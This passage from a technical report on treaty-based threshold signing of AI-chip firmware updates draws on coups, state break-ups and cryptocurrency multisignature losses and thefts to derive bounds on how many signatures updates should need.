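| Neither | Lost | Lost |

Suppose that in a 5-of-7 scheme, four undisputed holders sign an update and a coup government supplies the fifth signature. Every chip will accept the update. States that recognise the new government will consider it legitimate, while the others will call it a forgery with only four genuine approvals. Raising the threshold to 6 would require one more signature but wouldn't resolve the disagreement over the coup government's signature.

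Venezuela's gold at the Bank of England gives an idea of how long such a disagreement can last. In 2019 Britain recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as president while Nicolás Maduro still governed from Caracas, and rival boards of Venezuela's central bank each claimed the right to instruct the Bank of England. The gold has been frozen since 2019 (Lopez, 2026, *Venezuela Asks Britain for $1.95bn of Gold Buried Under London*). In August 2026 Venezuela's government said it was working with an opposition group to recover the gold (De La Cruz, 2026, *President Delcy Rodríguez reiterates efforts to recover Venezuelan gold retained in England*), but in late October interim president Delcy Rodríguez was still demanding its return (Jamaica Observer, 2026, *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold*). She had also told her foreign ministry and attorney general to press the claim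 (Martinez, 2026, *Venezuela Orders Action to Win Back Gold*).

The 31 tonnes of Venezuelan gold in London are worth about $4 billion, roughly twice their value when an English court considered them in 2022, according to Martinez (2026), in *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London*. A long delay is harder to tolerate for a missing signature than for gold, because a dispute of more than six years would outlast at least 24 consecutive 90-day firmware lifetimes.

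The Bank of England also physically holds the gold, so it can withhold it until a court decides whom the bank should obey. No similar custodian sits between a signing device and a chip. If the device is in Caracas and the government there can operate it, the chips will accept its signatures whatever a judge in London decides. If the court rules for the government in Caracas but exiled officials have taken the device, that government still can't sign.

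Afghanistan's reserves also depended on a custodian. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion that the Afghan central bank kept in New York. The Taliban controlled the bank's offices but couldn't move that money without American cooperation. If a signing device in Kabul had controlled the money, they might have been able to move it without anyone's permission.

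A legal ruling can still matter if the other holders act on it. They can remove the disputed holder or issue new shares if enough of them agree on whom to recognise.

### When a holder breaks up

The collapse of the Soviet Union in December 1991 left strategic nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and tactical weapons in most of the 15 new states, according to *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994* (1995). For a few weeks, the central authority was also in dispute. Interfax (2021) reports that after the leaders of three republics met to decide the union's future, Gorbachev said they had no right to decide it alone. Meanwhile, Russia's foreign minister wanted an orderly transfer of the "nuclear button" within days.

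The new states settled some matters of succession easily. On 21 December they supported Russia's keeping the Soviet seat on the UN Security Council, in a decision reproduced by Just Security (2022). Control of the weapons was harder to settle, because legal authority over them and practical control of them were no longer held by the same parties.

On 30 December the new states agreed in Minsk that the Russian president could decide to use nuclear weapons only with the agreement of the leaders of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, according to Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow-based journal. This rule resembled a 4-of-4 threshold, but President Yeltsin explained in the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the four states would take the decision, and then the Russian president and the commander of the joint forces would do everything technically required. The consent of the other three states was thus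 a legal condition and perhaps nothing more. In a real 4-of-4 signature scheme, Russia could not have produced a valid signature without them.

Ukraine's position was ambiguous. It had inherited the world's third largest nuclear force, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute. According to a Ukrainian document from the archive, Ukraine had administrative control over the forces on its territory, while the joint command had operational control. Ukraine claimed ownership of the weapons and could not be made to give them up quickly, but it could not use the warheads and did not intend to acquire that ability.

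The tactical weapons were reportedly back in Russia by the end of 1992, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*. The presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine did not agree on the strategic weapons in Ukraine until January 1994, more than two years after the break-up. Eight 90-day firmware lifetimes would have passed in that time. Throughout, outsiders knew where the weapons were and roughly who controlled them, but this did not settle who had the right to decide.

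States rarely break up. The Center for Systemic Peace lists five forcible secessions, including Bangladesh and South Sudan, and four voluntary dissolutions, including Czechoslovakia. Adding the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia makes eleven break-ups in 12,000 country-years, or about 0.1% per country per year. Secessions usually leave the original government in place with its key, and excluding them lowers the rate to about 0.05%.

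States also merge, as Germany, Vietnam and Yemen did. If two holders in a 5-of-7 scheme became one state, its government would control two shares and need only one partner to block every update. The treaty should therefore specify in advance which share lapses after a merger and which state inherits a share after a break-up.

### Lost and obsolete hardware

A state can lose its share without any political event. The device holding it may burn or fail, or the only official who knows the passcode may die. Unless a backup exists, the loss is permanent. Other states may learn of it only when the next signature doesn't arrive, and a holder that never tests its device may not know either. A state can also claim to have lost a share that it still has. Such a claim would be hard to disprove, as Petrie and Aarne's remarks on unsigned updates imply, because the state may have secret copies.

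Obsolescence is easier to foresee. A device may still hold its share after its maker stops selling parts, or after the chips move to a signature algorithm it can't run. Holders can schedule replacements years ahead if they can still buy and inspect the hardware, but a state that depends on a foreign maker may not be able to. The missiles in Ukraine still needed Russian technical support after independence. A Russian account of talks between the two countries, published by the National Security Archive, describes plans for Russia to carry out warranty work on the missiles and supervise their operation. Similarly, a holder may have full legal control of its share while only a rival state's company can repair the device.

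No public record gives failure rates for state-held signing devices of this kind. Corporate and cryptocurrency key losses offer a rough comparison, but the number entered in the form still has to be a judgement.

### Causes that hit several holders at once

Most of these risks can affect more than one state at a time. If three of seven holders belong to the same alliance, one war could keep all three from signing, and a 5-of-7 scheme would stop working. Three unconnected holders, each with a 1% yearly risk, would all fail in the same year only about once in a million years. Even a rare shared cause can therefore matter far more than coincidence, so any calculation of k has to include shared causes.

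Sanctions by a bloc can have the same effect even if every share stays intact. If four holders refuse to deal with the other three, neither side has the five signatures needed. In a five-two split, the larger side could still sign, so the designer needs to consider which coalitions are likely as well as how many states might be sanctioned.

If seven states buy the same signing device, a single technical fault may also affect all of them at once. A flaw that erases shares would threaten liveness, while one that reveals them could give an attacker a full quorum. Buying from different makers reduces the risk if their products don't contain the same chip or cryptographic code.

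Political upheavals can also cluster. The Soviet Union and Yugoslavia both broke up in the early 1990s. allAfrica raises the possibility that coup plotters copy one another, noting that the Benin attempt came a week after a successful coup in Guinea-Bissau and shortly after another in Madagascar. Fazal argues in *State Death* that the United States has upheld the norm against conquest, which may explain why conquest has been rare since 1945. If so, a change in American policy could raise the risk for several holders at once, and estimates based on the post-war average would miss the increase.

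### A form for estimating yearly rates

A designer can complete the form below once for each holder, narrowing the ranges where they have specific knowledge of that state. In the rows based on data, the two ends of each range come from different populations or periods, such as Europe and the world for coups, and choosing a point between them is still a judgement. The ranges marked as judgement are only starting points for argument, and reviewers should record their reasons for changing them.

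The rows overlap, so their rates should not simply be added. For example, coup attempts include successful coups, and a war may bring sanctions. Political refusal depends on the update, so it needs a probability for each kind of update instead of a yearly rate. Shared causes need a separate form for each group of holders they could affect at the same time.

| Cause | Likely effect on the share | Yearly range | Likely duration | Basis |
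|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup attempt, including failures | Possible capture | 0.6–4% | Days, but a copied share stays unsafe | Data: Europe and world, from 1950 |
| Successful coup | Captured, lost or disputed | 0.2–2% | Possibly years | Data: Europe and world, from 1950 |
| Conquest or occupation | Captured | 0.03–0.5% | Years or decades | Data: since 1950 and 1816–1945 |
| Break-up of the state | Disputed or lost | 0.05–0.1% | About two years for weapons in Ukraine | Data, but only 11 events |
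| War without occupation | Lost or temporarily unusable | 0.1–2% | Weeks to permanent | Judgement |
| Sanctions that prevent signing | Withheld | 0.5–5% | Possibly years | Judgement |
| Lost or obsolete hardware | Lost | 0.1–2% | Permanent without a backup | Judgement |
| Political refusal | Withheld | Estimate for each kind of update | Until the state changes its mind | Judgement |
| Shared war, sanctions or hardware fault | Several shares affected together | 0.1–2% for each group | Depends on the cause | Judgement |

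## Learning from lost and stolen multisignature keys

Many companies that hold cryptocurrency protect it with a k-of-n rule, which requires signatures from at least k of n keys. They have used such arrangements for years and have sometimes lost keys. When the rule fails, the money at stake usually leads to lawsuits and detailed public statements, so outsiders can often work out which keys were lost or stolen and who held them.

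A cryptocurrency wallet is a key, or set of keys, that can move funds recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers. Normally nobody can move the funds without the keys, and no administrator can issue new ones. If too many holders lose their keys, the funds are stuck. Chips would be stuck in a similar way if too few states remained to sign even a new table of signers.

### Owners who lost access

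StakeHound, a Swiss company, accepted deposits of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and locked them up to help run the network in return for rewards. In December 2020 it arranged a 3-of-4 threshold key for withdrawing this ether later. In June 2021 it said that two of the four shares were lost and that it might be unable to withdraw 38,178 ether. The ether was worth $74.4 million at the time, according to Fernau in *Stakehound Accuses Fireblocks of Losing $74M of ETH*.

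Fireblocks, a company that sells security systems for digital assets, held both shares. Celsius Network, a bankrupt lender, had deposited much of the ether. According to its court filing, *Motion Pursuant to Bankruptcy Rule 2004 for Order Allowing Discovery on Fireblocks* (2026), Fireblocks held the shares in encrypted form, and only two other private keys could decrypt them. Once those keys were gone, the shares were useless even if every copy of them survived. Losing two shares is enough to block a 3-of-4 scheme, so trouble at one company was enough to stop all withdrawals.

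The companies disagree about who was at fault. In a statement quoted in The Block's *Staking company serves Fireblocks with a lawsuit over private keys*, StakeHound accused Fireblocks of generating its private keys outside a production environment, leaving them out of its backup and then losing them. Fireblocks replied that the customer had generated the keys, that Fireblocks had no contractual duty to store them, and that StakeHound had never backed them up with an outside company as advised. The Celsius filing partly supports StakeHound, because it quotes a Fireblocks co-founder's message that the "entire key will be generated on our end". But Celsius concedes in the filing that the final arrangement differed from these early discussions, and Celsius itself hopes to claim money from Fireblocks.

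StakeHound sued Fireblocks in Israel in June 2021, and the case was still open in March 2026, according to Celsius Network. Celsius also sued StakeHound, alleging that it had used the lost keys as a reason to keep 25,000 ether they did not protect as well as the 35,000 they did, according to Blockworks' *Celsius sues StakeHound to recoup $150M MATIC, ETH and DOT* (2023). The companies settled at the end of 2023. StakeHound handed over more than 27,500 ether and other tokens, together worth over $105 million, and a stake in a pending suit against a third party, according to Akin (2024), the law firm that represented Celsius. The parties' documents still differ on how much ether the missing shares had protected. Celsius's 2026 filing puts its inaccessible ether at about 25,000, not 35,000.

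Prime Trust, a Las Vegas company, held cryptocurrency for other businesses. In 2018 it created a wallet whose signers each needed a small hardware device, with recovery phrases engraved on steel in case the devices went missing. It later moved its customers' funds to a new system and marked the old wallet as inactive. According to *Nevada seeks to impound assets of a crypto wallet firm* (Kharif, 2023), new managers then took over, and the company began offering the old wallet to customers again in January 2021. When a customer asked for a large withdrawal around December 2021, Prime Trust discovered that it had neither the devices nor the engraved plates.

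For months, the company did not tell its customers or regulators about the lost wallet. It spent $76.4 million on replacement ether to meet withdrawals, according to its bankruptcy filing, cited in 404 Media's *The Wallet Event*. Nevada's regulators said the money came from other customers' accounts. By June 2023 Prime Trust owed clients $85.7 million in ordinary currency and had $2.9 million. The shortfall was not much larger than the amount it had spent on ether. It filed for bankruptcy that August, with $38.9 million still in the wallet. 404 Media treats the lost wallet as the main cause, but Blockworks' *Prime Core fell victim to mismanagement, felt ‘ripple effect’ from crypto winter* also describes losses after the collapse of the cryptocurrency Terra. *Prime Core Ch. 11 Admin Says It Cashed Out Crypto For $35M* (Archer, 2025) reports that by October 2025 the bankruptcy administrator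 had raised about $35 million by selling the company's other cryptocurrency and expected to start paying creditors early the next year.

At Multichain, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, a network of servers supposedly held the keys jointly, so that no single server could sign. In May 2023 Chinese police detained its chief executive, known as Zhaojun. According to a statement the team published that July, the servers all ran under his personal cloud account, and the police had also taken his computers, phones and recovery phrases. The service kept running for a while, but nobody left on the team could log in to repair it. In early July somebody moved about $125 million of users' tokens to unknown addresses, and Multichain shut down a week later. After one arrest the team could no longer use any of the shares, but somebody else could evidently still sign, so in Eyal's terms the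 whole key had gone from safe to stolen.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the leading academic society for cryptography, had a much less damaging failure. In autumn 2025 its members voted for three directors and four officers through Helios, an online system that encrypts the ballots. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and Helios needed all three parts to produce a result. After voting closed on 16 November, two trustees supplied their parts, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his, so the IACR voided the election. The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", according to Turner, in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*.

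The IACR had required all three trustees to decrypt the votes so that no two could do so secretly. heise online's *WTF* remarks that a group of cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) had already warned that human trustees rarely have a clear understanding of their responsibilities. For the second vote, the IACR wrote clearer procedures for handling keys and lowered the threshold to two of three trustees.

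That change gave up the protection against two colluding trustees, as readers pointed out in the comments under Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). One of them suggested 3 of 5 instead. Three trustees would still have to collude, but the association could count the votes even if it lost two keys. However, there would be ten groups of three who could collude instead of one, and the association would have to find two more people who can look after a key. States can also add holders without lowering k if they can find suitable ones.

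The second vote ran from 21 November to 20 December (IACR, 2025). The association could issue new keys and ask everyone to vote again, so the lost key caused only a delay of about five weeks and some embarrassment.

### Thefts that reached the threshold

Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for its online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a bridge, which locks up funds on one blockchain while people use matching tokens on another. Each withdrawal needed approval from five of nine servers. Sky Mavis ran four of them. Another belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation of players and investors, which let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf in November 2021 to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended the following month, but nobody revoked Sky Mavis's permission to sign.

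In March 2022, attackers broke into Sky Mavis, took over its four servers, and used the forgotten permission to get a fifth signature. They stole 173,600 ether and 25.5 million dollar-backed tokens, together worth about $600 million. Sky Mavis noticed six days later, after a user complained that they couldn't make a withdrawal.

The bridge required signatures from five of nine holders, but thieves got all five by breaking into one company. Sky Mavis then raised the threshold to eight, which would have stopped the same attack. But the change also cut the number of missing holders needed to block withdrawals from five to two, so an outage at Sky Mavis, which ran four of the servers, could stop every withdrawal. Sky Mavis also promised to bring in more organisations to run servers. If the newcomers really do run their own, this protects against theft without giving one company the power to halt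 the bridge.

Horizon, a bridge run by the blockchain company Harmony, needed only two of five signatures. Thieves took about $100 million from it in June 2022. Harmony said that it had stored the keys encrypted and that the attackers had decrypted some of them. It then raised the threshold to four of five. A higher threshold helps much more if different organisations keep the keys, because a thief who can get at two keys in one company's storage may be able to get at four.

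A reviewer of a chip scheme should therefore count parties as well as shares. For each government or company, the reviewer can list every share that it could use and every share that it could disable, including through hosting, maintenance contracts and old permissions. The real barrier to forgery is the smallest number of parties that could together use k shares, and the real blocking minority is the smallest number that could together disable n − k + 1. At Ronin, one party could use enough shares to sign, although the rule required five signatures. At StakeHound, one party could disable enough shares to block signing, although the rule tolerated the loss of any single share. The IACR's three trustees seem to have been independent, but its rule did not tolerate the loss of even one share.

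The same thing could happen in a 5-of-7 scheme for chips. Suppose two small states can't afford secure signing facilities and ask a large ally, which is also a holder, to host theirs. The treaty would still list seven sovereign holders, but the ally could disable three shares, which is enough to block every update. If it could also operate the hosted devices, it would need only two more signatures to approve an update.

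### Signers who approved the wrong transaction

Thieves don't need to steal shares if they can trick the holders into signing. The exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in ether this way in February 2025, the largest cryptocurrency theft to that date. Its staff approved transfers through a web page supplied by Safe, a maker of wallet software. The attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the page so that it behaved differently for Bybit's wallet. Three signers approved what looked like a routine transfer but was actually a change that gave the attackers control of the wallet.

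Requiring a second company's signature did not prevent a theft from WazirX, an Indian exchange. Its wallet needed four of six signatures, three from WazirX and one from Liminal, a firm that specialises in holding digital assets. In July 2024 thieves obtained all four and took about $230 million. WazirX said its staff had signed a different transaction from the one Liminal's interface displayed, and Liminal denied that its systems were to blame.

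At Radiant Capital, a lending platform, three of eleven signers had to approve important changes. In 2024 an attacker posing as a former contractor sent a developer an infected file, which the developer shared with colleagues for comment. The malware then showed the signers ordinary transactions on their screens while sending malicious ones to their signing devices. Radiant lost about $50 million. The three signers used separate machines and keys, but they belonged to a team whose members trusted files from one another.

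Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million in April 2026. By its account, the attackers used social engineering to obtain two approvals from its five-member security council, probably by misrepresenting what the members were signing. Solana transactions normally expire within a couple of minutes, but the attackers used a feature that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely. This let them collect the approvals in advance and submit them when they were ready. Attackers could trick an AI chip's key holders in the same way if the chip accepts signatures that don't expire.

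A higher k may do little against this kind of attack. Suppose each signer, checking independently, has a one-in-ten chance of approving a false transaction. Three signers would all approve it once in a thousand attempts, and five once in 100,000. But if they all rely on the same altered page, a page that fools the first signer will probably fool the fifth too. Extra signers still help a little, since one of them may be unusually careful and raise the alarm, but only if that signer has another way to check the transaction.

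Holders have a better chance of checking a firmware update before signing it than a cryptocurrency transfer. Updates are infrequent, so each state has time to review the source code, compile it on its own machines and compare the resulting hash with the one its device is about to sign. An altered web page at a shared supplier would then not deceive them. This works only if the developers ensure that everyone who compiles the same code gets exactly the same file. It also requires skilled staff in every holder state. A state without them will be tempted to accept an ally's word, and its signature would then add little protection.

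### Code faults that look like key failures

In November 2017, 587 multisignature wallets on Ethereum, holding about 514,000 ether, froze even though their owners still had all their keys. Parity Technologies had written the wallets to rely on one shared piece of code stored on the blockchain. A user discovered that nobody had claimed ownership of this code, claimed it and then deleted it. Without the code, the wallets could not act on their owners' signatures.

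A more recent fault had the opposite effect. Liquid is a blockchain whose tokens, called L-BTC, are supposed to match the bitcoin that a group of signers holds in reserve. In 2026 somebody exploited a bug to create about 4,000 L-BTC without the matching bitcoin. According to *liquid hack* (Narula, 2026), none of the signing keys were compromised, and the signers' systems seem to have worked as intended apart from the bug.

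Both cases show what could go wrong in a guarantee processor. A bug in the code that counts signatures could make a chip reject valid updates, as the Parity wallets did, or accept invalid ones. If every chip runs the same code, one bug affects all of them. No choice of k would have prevented either case, and neither provides evidence about how often holders lose keys.

The table compares the cases. Its fourth column lists the parties whose failure was enough to cause the loss, and there are often fewer of them than one would expect from the formal rule.

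| Case | Formal rule | What failed | Whose failure was enough | Loss and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StakeHound, 2021 | 3 of 4 | Two shares became unreadable | One company | 38,178 ether by StakeHound's count. Still in court in 2026. |
| Prime Trust, 2021 | Several signers | Devices and recovery plates went missing | One company | $38.9 million stuck in 2023. Bankruptcy. |
| Multichain, 2023 | Key divided among servers | Police detained the account owner | One person | About $125 million taken. Service closed. |
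| IACR, 2025 | 3 of 3 | A trustee lost a key | One person | Election rerun with 2 of 3. |
| Ronin, 2022 | 5 of 9 | Attackers controlled five signers | One company | About $600 million. Threshold raised to 8. |
| Harmony, 2022 | 2 of 5 | Attackers decrypted stored keys | One company | About $100 million. Threshold raised to 4. |
| WazirX, 2024 | 4 of 6 | Signers approved a false transaction | Disputed between two companies | About $230 million. |
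| Radiant, 2024 | 3 of 11 | Malware deceived signers | Three people on one team | About $50 million. |
| Bybit, 2025 | Three signatures | An altered web page deceived signers | One software supplier | About $1.5 billion. |
| Drift, 2026 | 2 of 5 | Attackers obtained approvals in advance | Two council members | About $285 million. |
| Parity, 2017 | Set by each wallet's owners | A user deleted shared code | One software supplier | About 514,000 ether frozen. |
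| Liquid, 2026 | A group of signers | A bug let somebody create tokens | Faulty code | About 4,000 L-BTC created. |

### Why the cases give no failure rate

Apart from the two code faults, the table contains six thefts and four lockouts. Thefts are much easier to notice than lockouts, because the stolen funds move on a public ledger and customers soon complain, although at Ronin this took six days. A designer who took these counts at face value could therefore overestimate the risk of theft relative to lockout and set k too high.

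Lost shares attract no such attention. StakeHound's depositors could not withdraw their ether until Ethereum introduced withdrawals in April 2023, so they could have remained unaware of the loss for more than two years if Fireblocks had not run a recovery drill in April 2021. Prime Trust offered customers a wallet for most of a year before discovering that it could not open the wallet. Other companies may have lost keys to wallets they have not yet tried to use.

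Many losses cause no failure. If two holders in a 5-of-7 scheme lose their shares, the other five can still sign, so there is no lockout to report. Published lockouts therefore include only the cases where enough shares were lost to block signing. A designer estimating how often a single share disappears also needs to know about the losses that didn't block signing.

Even a complete list of failures wouldn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many comparable wallets there are or how long their owners have kept them. Ten failures in a year would mean a rate of 1% if there were 1,000 such wallets and 0.01% if there were 100,000. A bridge holding $600 million is also a far more attractive target for thieves than a family's savings, and a chip-signing key would probably be a more attractive target than either. So the cases can't replace the judgement ranges for lost hardware in the form for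 estimating states' yearly rates.

Ronin and StakeHound give a stronger reason for wanting independent holders than the table does. In both cases, the shares failed together because one company was looking after them. The table shows that one company or one person was often enough to cause a failure, which is consistent with independence preventing failures. But if hardly any companies used independent holders in the first place, nearly every failure would involve a single organisation whether or not independence helped.

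### Where states differ from companies

States would probably avoid some of these mistakes. Sky Mavis obtained its fifth signature because a friendly organisation had let it sign on its behalf to save trouble, which rival powers are unlikely to do for each other. States can also afford guarded buildings and permanent staff. But a state must keep its share for decades, through many changes of government. Prime Trust lost track of its devices within four years, after one change of system and one change of management.

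Cryptocurrency wallets and chip schemes may have more similar attackers than victims. The FBI attributed the Ronin, Harmony and Bybit thefts to North Korean hackers, so these companies were already facing a state. Chip-key holders could expect attention from larger intelligence services, which might also bribe or threaten officials. A cryptocurrency thief wants to move the money as soon as possible, which reveals the theft, but an intelligence service that had copied one or two shares might keep quiet for years while it looked for more. A long period without visible thefts would therefore be less reassuring for a chip scheme than for a wallet.

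Courts are also less useful to states than to companies. Celsius recovered tens of thousands of ether from StakeHound because a judge could freeze StakeHound's assets, and Prime Trust's creditors had a bankruptcy court to divide what was left. If a state carelessly loses its key share, no court can order it to pay for the idle chips unless the states create one by treaty.

### Whether anyone can issue new keys

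One large advantage of chips over cryptocurrency wallets is that, in principle, somebody may be able to give them new keys. The manufacturer could build in a recovery procedure, or technicians could visit data centres and replace the processor that checks signatures. Replacing processors would be slow and expensive, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody used the visit to install something else. But the chips would not be lost for good, whereas StakeHound's ether appears to be.

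People who control a blockchain's software can sometimes override its keys, so the contrast with blockchains is only partial. After a 2026 attack on Kelp, a cryptocurrency platform, the Security Council of a network called Arbitrum froze and moved about 30,766 ether without the attackers' private keys, according to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*. The Parity owners got no such help. Ethereum had no equivalent council, and when ether holders voted in 2018 on a proposal to restore the deleted code, the holders of most of the ether counted in the vote opposed it. Some opponents thought that rescuing one group of owners would weaken everyone else's confidence that the ledger was final.

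A recovery power over chips would raise the same objection more strongly. Arbitrum's council can act in an emergency only if nine of its twelve members agree. If a chip manufacturer can install new keys on its own, a thief who breaks into the manufacturer, or a government that gives it orders, can take over the chips despite a 5-of-7 rule. The states would have to require a threshold of signatures for recovery too, and choose holders who are unlikely to disappear at the same time as the first seven.

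## Finding the range in which the threshold must lie

A designer can rule out many values of the threshold k by deciding how many failures of each kind the scheme must withstand and then counting holders. This doesn't require precise failure rates, which neither the history of states nor the record of cryptocurrency wallets provides.

### Captured and missing holders

Suppose the scheme has to withstand c captured holders. Any k of them can forge an update, so k must be at least c + 1. If signing also has to continue with m holders missing, the remaining n − m must be enough for a quorum, so k can be at most n − m. Together, the limits are

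c + 1 ≤ k ≤ n − m.

The threshold k is the number of key holders, out of n, who must sign. It must be at least c + 1, so that c captured holders cannot sign on their own, and at most n − m, so that the remaining holders can still sign when m are absent. A threshold can meet both conditions only if n is at least c + m + 1. With seven holders, two captured and two absent, k can be 3, 4 or 5.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) introduced the polynomial method of dividing a key. It begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that the cabinet opens only if at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Each group of five needs a lock that none of its members can open, and two groups can't share that lock because together they have at least six members and must be able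 to open everything. Eleven people can form 462 groups of five, so they need 462 locks. With the polynomial method, each scientist holds one number instead.

For storing a key, Shamir suggests n = 2k − 1, where n is the number of shares and k is the number needed to reconstruct the key. The owner can then recover the key after losing k − 1 shares, and opponents can't reconstruct it even if they learn k − 1 of the remaining k. With seven holders, k is 4. If a fire destroyed three shares and a spy copied three of the other four, the key would still be recoverable and secret.

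That result depends on the owner still having the pieces that the spy copied, which Eyal would call leaked rather than stolen. If the spy instead takes the three pieces, the owner has only one left. A 4-of-7 scheme therefore survives only three failures instead of six when the failures can be any mix of fires and thefts. A designer should include in m every captured holder that might stop signing for the legitimate side, as a government installed by a coup might well do.

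George Blakley published a different method in the same year. When k is 3, each share describes a plane, and the key is hidden in the single point where any three of the planes meet. Blakley treated the loss of a share and its betrayal to an opponent as separate dangers. The inequality above also separates them, so c and m can differ, unlike in Shamir's suggestion, where they are equal.

The lower limit on k also assumes that k − 1 shares are worthless to a thief. This is true of Shamir's and Blakley's methods, but not of the ramp schemes in *Security of Ramp Schemes* (Blakley and Meadows, 1985), which make shares smaller by letting some information leak to a thief with fewer than k of them. In one of the paper's examples, a magazine wants to protect a mailing list that fills 12 rolls of tape. A true 4-of-6 scheme would take 72 rolls and a ramp scheme only 24, but a competitor with two or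 three of the six boxes of tape would learn something about the list. A signing key is tiny, so states have no reason to accept a leak in exchange for smaller shares.

### Two valid updates that conflict

A stored key has only one value, but holders can sign any number of updates, and two may contradict each other. Suppose that in a 4-of-7 scheme, holders A, B, C and D sign a version 12 that caps training runs. D then joins E, F and G in signing another version 12 without the cap. Both updates have four valid signatures, and rollback protection can't distinguish them because they have the same version number. Each operator can install whichever it prefers. Only D has acted in bad faith, and the other six may each believe that theirs is the only version 12.

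Two quorums of k holders provide 2k signatures. Since there are only n holders, at least 2k − n of them must have signed both updates. If as many as f holders might do this, the overlap has to be larger than f:

2k − n > f, or k > (n + f) / 2.

With seven holders and f = 2, k must be at least 5 so that any two quorums share at least three holders. At least one of those three is honest and would have refused to sign the second update.

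Shamir's n = 2k − 1 guarantees an overlap of only one holder between any two signing groups. This works well for keeping a key safe, but it lets a single dishonest holder get two conflicting sets of rules approved by signing both. If k is half of n or less, two separate groups can approve conflicting updates without anyone signing twice.

With a multisignature, anyone who obtains both updates can see who signed twice. In a 5-of-7 scheme this would identify at least three holders, and that risk may deter some holders from signing both.

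Honest holders can also sign twice if they abandon a half-signed draft and then sign a replacement. Late signatures could still complete the abandoned draft. Designers could avoid this problem by giving each draft a final installation date, which the chip checks against its clock. Holders would then wait until that date had passed before signing a conflicting replacement.

When different kinds of update have different thresholds, a quorum of k₁ and a quorum of k₂ share at least k₁ + k₂ − n signers. Suppose there are seven holders, and replacing the whole system takes six signatures while adjusting a parameter takes four. A replacement and an adjustment share at least three signers, but two adjustments may share only one. Aarne and Petrie worry about secret lifetime extensions, which exploit the same weakness because an extension needs fewer signatures than an update.

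### Holders who may refuse instead

A holder that is willing to sign two updates may also be willing to sign none. If all f unreliable holders refuse, the others have to manage without them, so k can be at most n − f. The two limits are now

(n + f) / 2 < k ≤ n − f.

A threshold k can meet both limits only if n + f is less than 2n − 2f, which means n must be greater than 3f, so the smallest possible n is 3f + 1. With f = 2, that is seven holders, and the limits become 4.5 < k ≤ 5, so k must be 5. At k = 4, one holder who signs twice can let two conflicting updates both be approved, and at k = 6, two holders who refuse to sign can block every update.

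A silent holder has the same effect as one that refuses to sign, because either way the chip receives one fewer signature. The other holders often can't tell the two apart. Chaum, in *How to Keep a Secret Alive*, calls a key's trustee "lost" if it will never take part again and "missing" if it is absent but not known to be lost. The distinction matters when the group decides whether to replace the holder, but it doesn't change the upper limit on k, because a quorum that depends on a missing holder's return may never form.

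Fires and refusals therefore draw on the same allowance. If m is the total number of holders who may be absent for any reason, including the f who might refuse, k can be at most n − m, and the smallest workable group is

n = 2m + f + 1.

The scheme needs two more holders for each additional absence it must tolerate, and one more for each additional double signer. Suppose two of seven holders are unreliable and the designer also wants to allow for one honest holder losing its share. The scheme must then tolerate three absences (m = 3) and two double signers (f = 2), which requires nine holders and a threshold of 6.

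### Vetoes and unanimity

The upper limit also prevents a small group of holders from blocking an update. If k = n − m, then m holders can't block one but m + 1 can, so the smallest blocking minority is n − k + 1. Shamir considered this useful for groups of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", since the choice of k and n can let a large majority act and a large enough minority block the action.

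Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could have different numbers of votes, and that even some multinational companies might negotiate for a vote. Shamir's method allows this by giving some holders more pieces than others. For example, if a company needs three pieces to sign a cheque, the president could hold three, each vice-president two and each executive one. All the limits above still apply if c, m, f and n count votes instead of holders.

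Suppose three major blocs have three votes each and six smaller states have one each, making 15 votes, and an update needs 13. Each bloc can then block any update alone, and so can any three of the smaller states together. If a bloc had relied on the flexHEG report's figure of n − k, it would have accepted two votes, and the other 13 could have overruled it. But giving each bloc a veto also makes it a single point of failure, because losing any one bloc's votes stops all updates.

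If every holder must sign (k = n), losing any one share blocks signing, so an attacker who wants to freeze the rules only has to destroy the least well-guarded share. Adding holders makes forgery harder but also adds shares whose accidental loss would block signing. A lost holder is also hard to replace, because the group no longer has the k holders it needs to approve a replacement. In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, a majority could go on extending the old firmware after such a loss, but nobody could ever sign a new table of approvers. With k = n − 1, the scheme can survive one loss, and the remaining holders can replace the missing one.

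A state that insists on a veto can reduce the risk of losing its key by dividing the key among, say, three of its institutions, any two of which can sign for it. This protects against a fire or a forgotten passcode at one of them. It does little against a coup that takes over all three, and nothing if the state deliberately refuses to sign.

Losses can also leave a scheme that needs every remaining holder, as happens when a 5-of-7 scheme loses two. Chaum warns that when losses leave a group at or near its quorum, a few trustees acting together could gain a lot of leverage, because they can stop the others from recovering the key. The remaining holders should therefore replace the first lost member promptly, while the scheme can still tolerate another loss.

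### The feasible thresholds

The table lists every k above half of n for five group sizes. "Captures resisted" is k − 1, the most captured holders who still can't forge an update by themselves. "Losses survived" is n − k, where losses include holders who refuse or fall silent. The last column gives the largest f for which k meets both limits, so that f holders can neither get conflicting updates approved nor block signing. This f is the smaller of n − k and 2k − n − 1.

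| n | k | Captures resisted | Losses survived | Smallest overlap of two quorums | Largest f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
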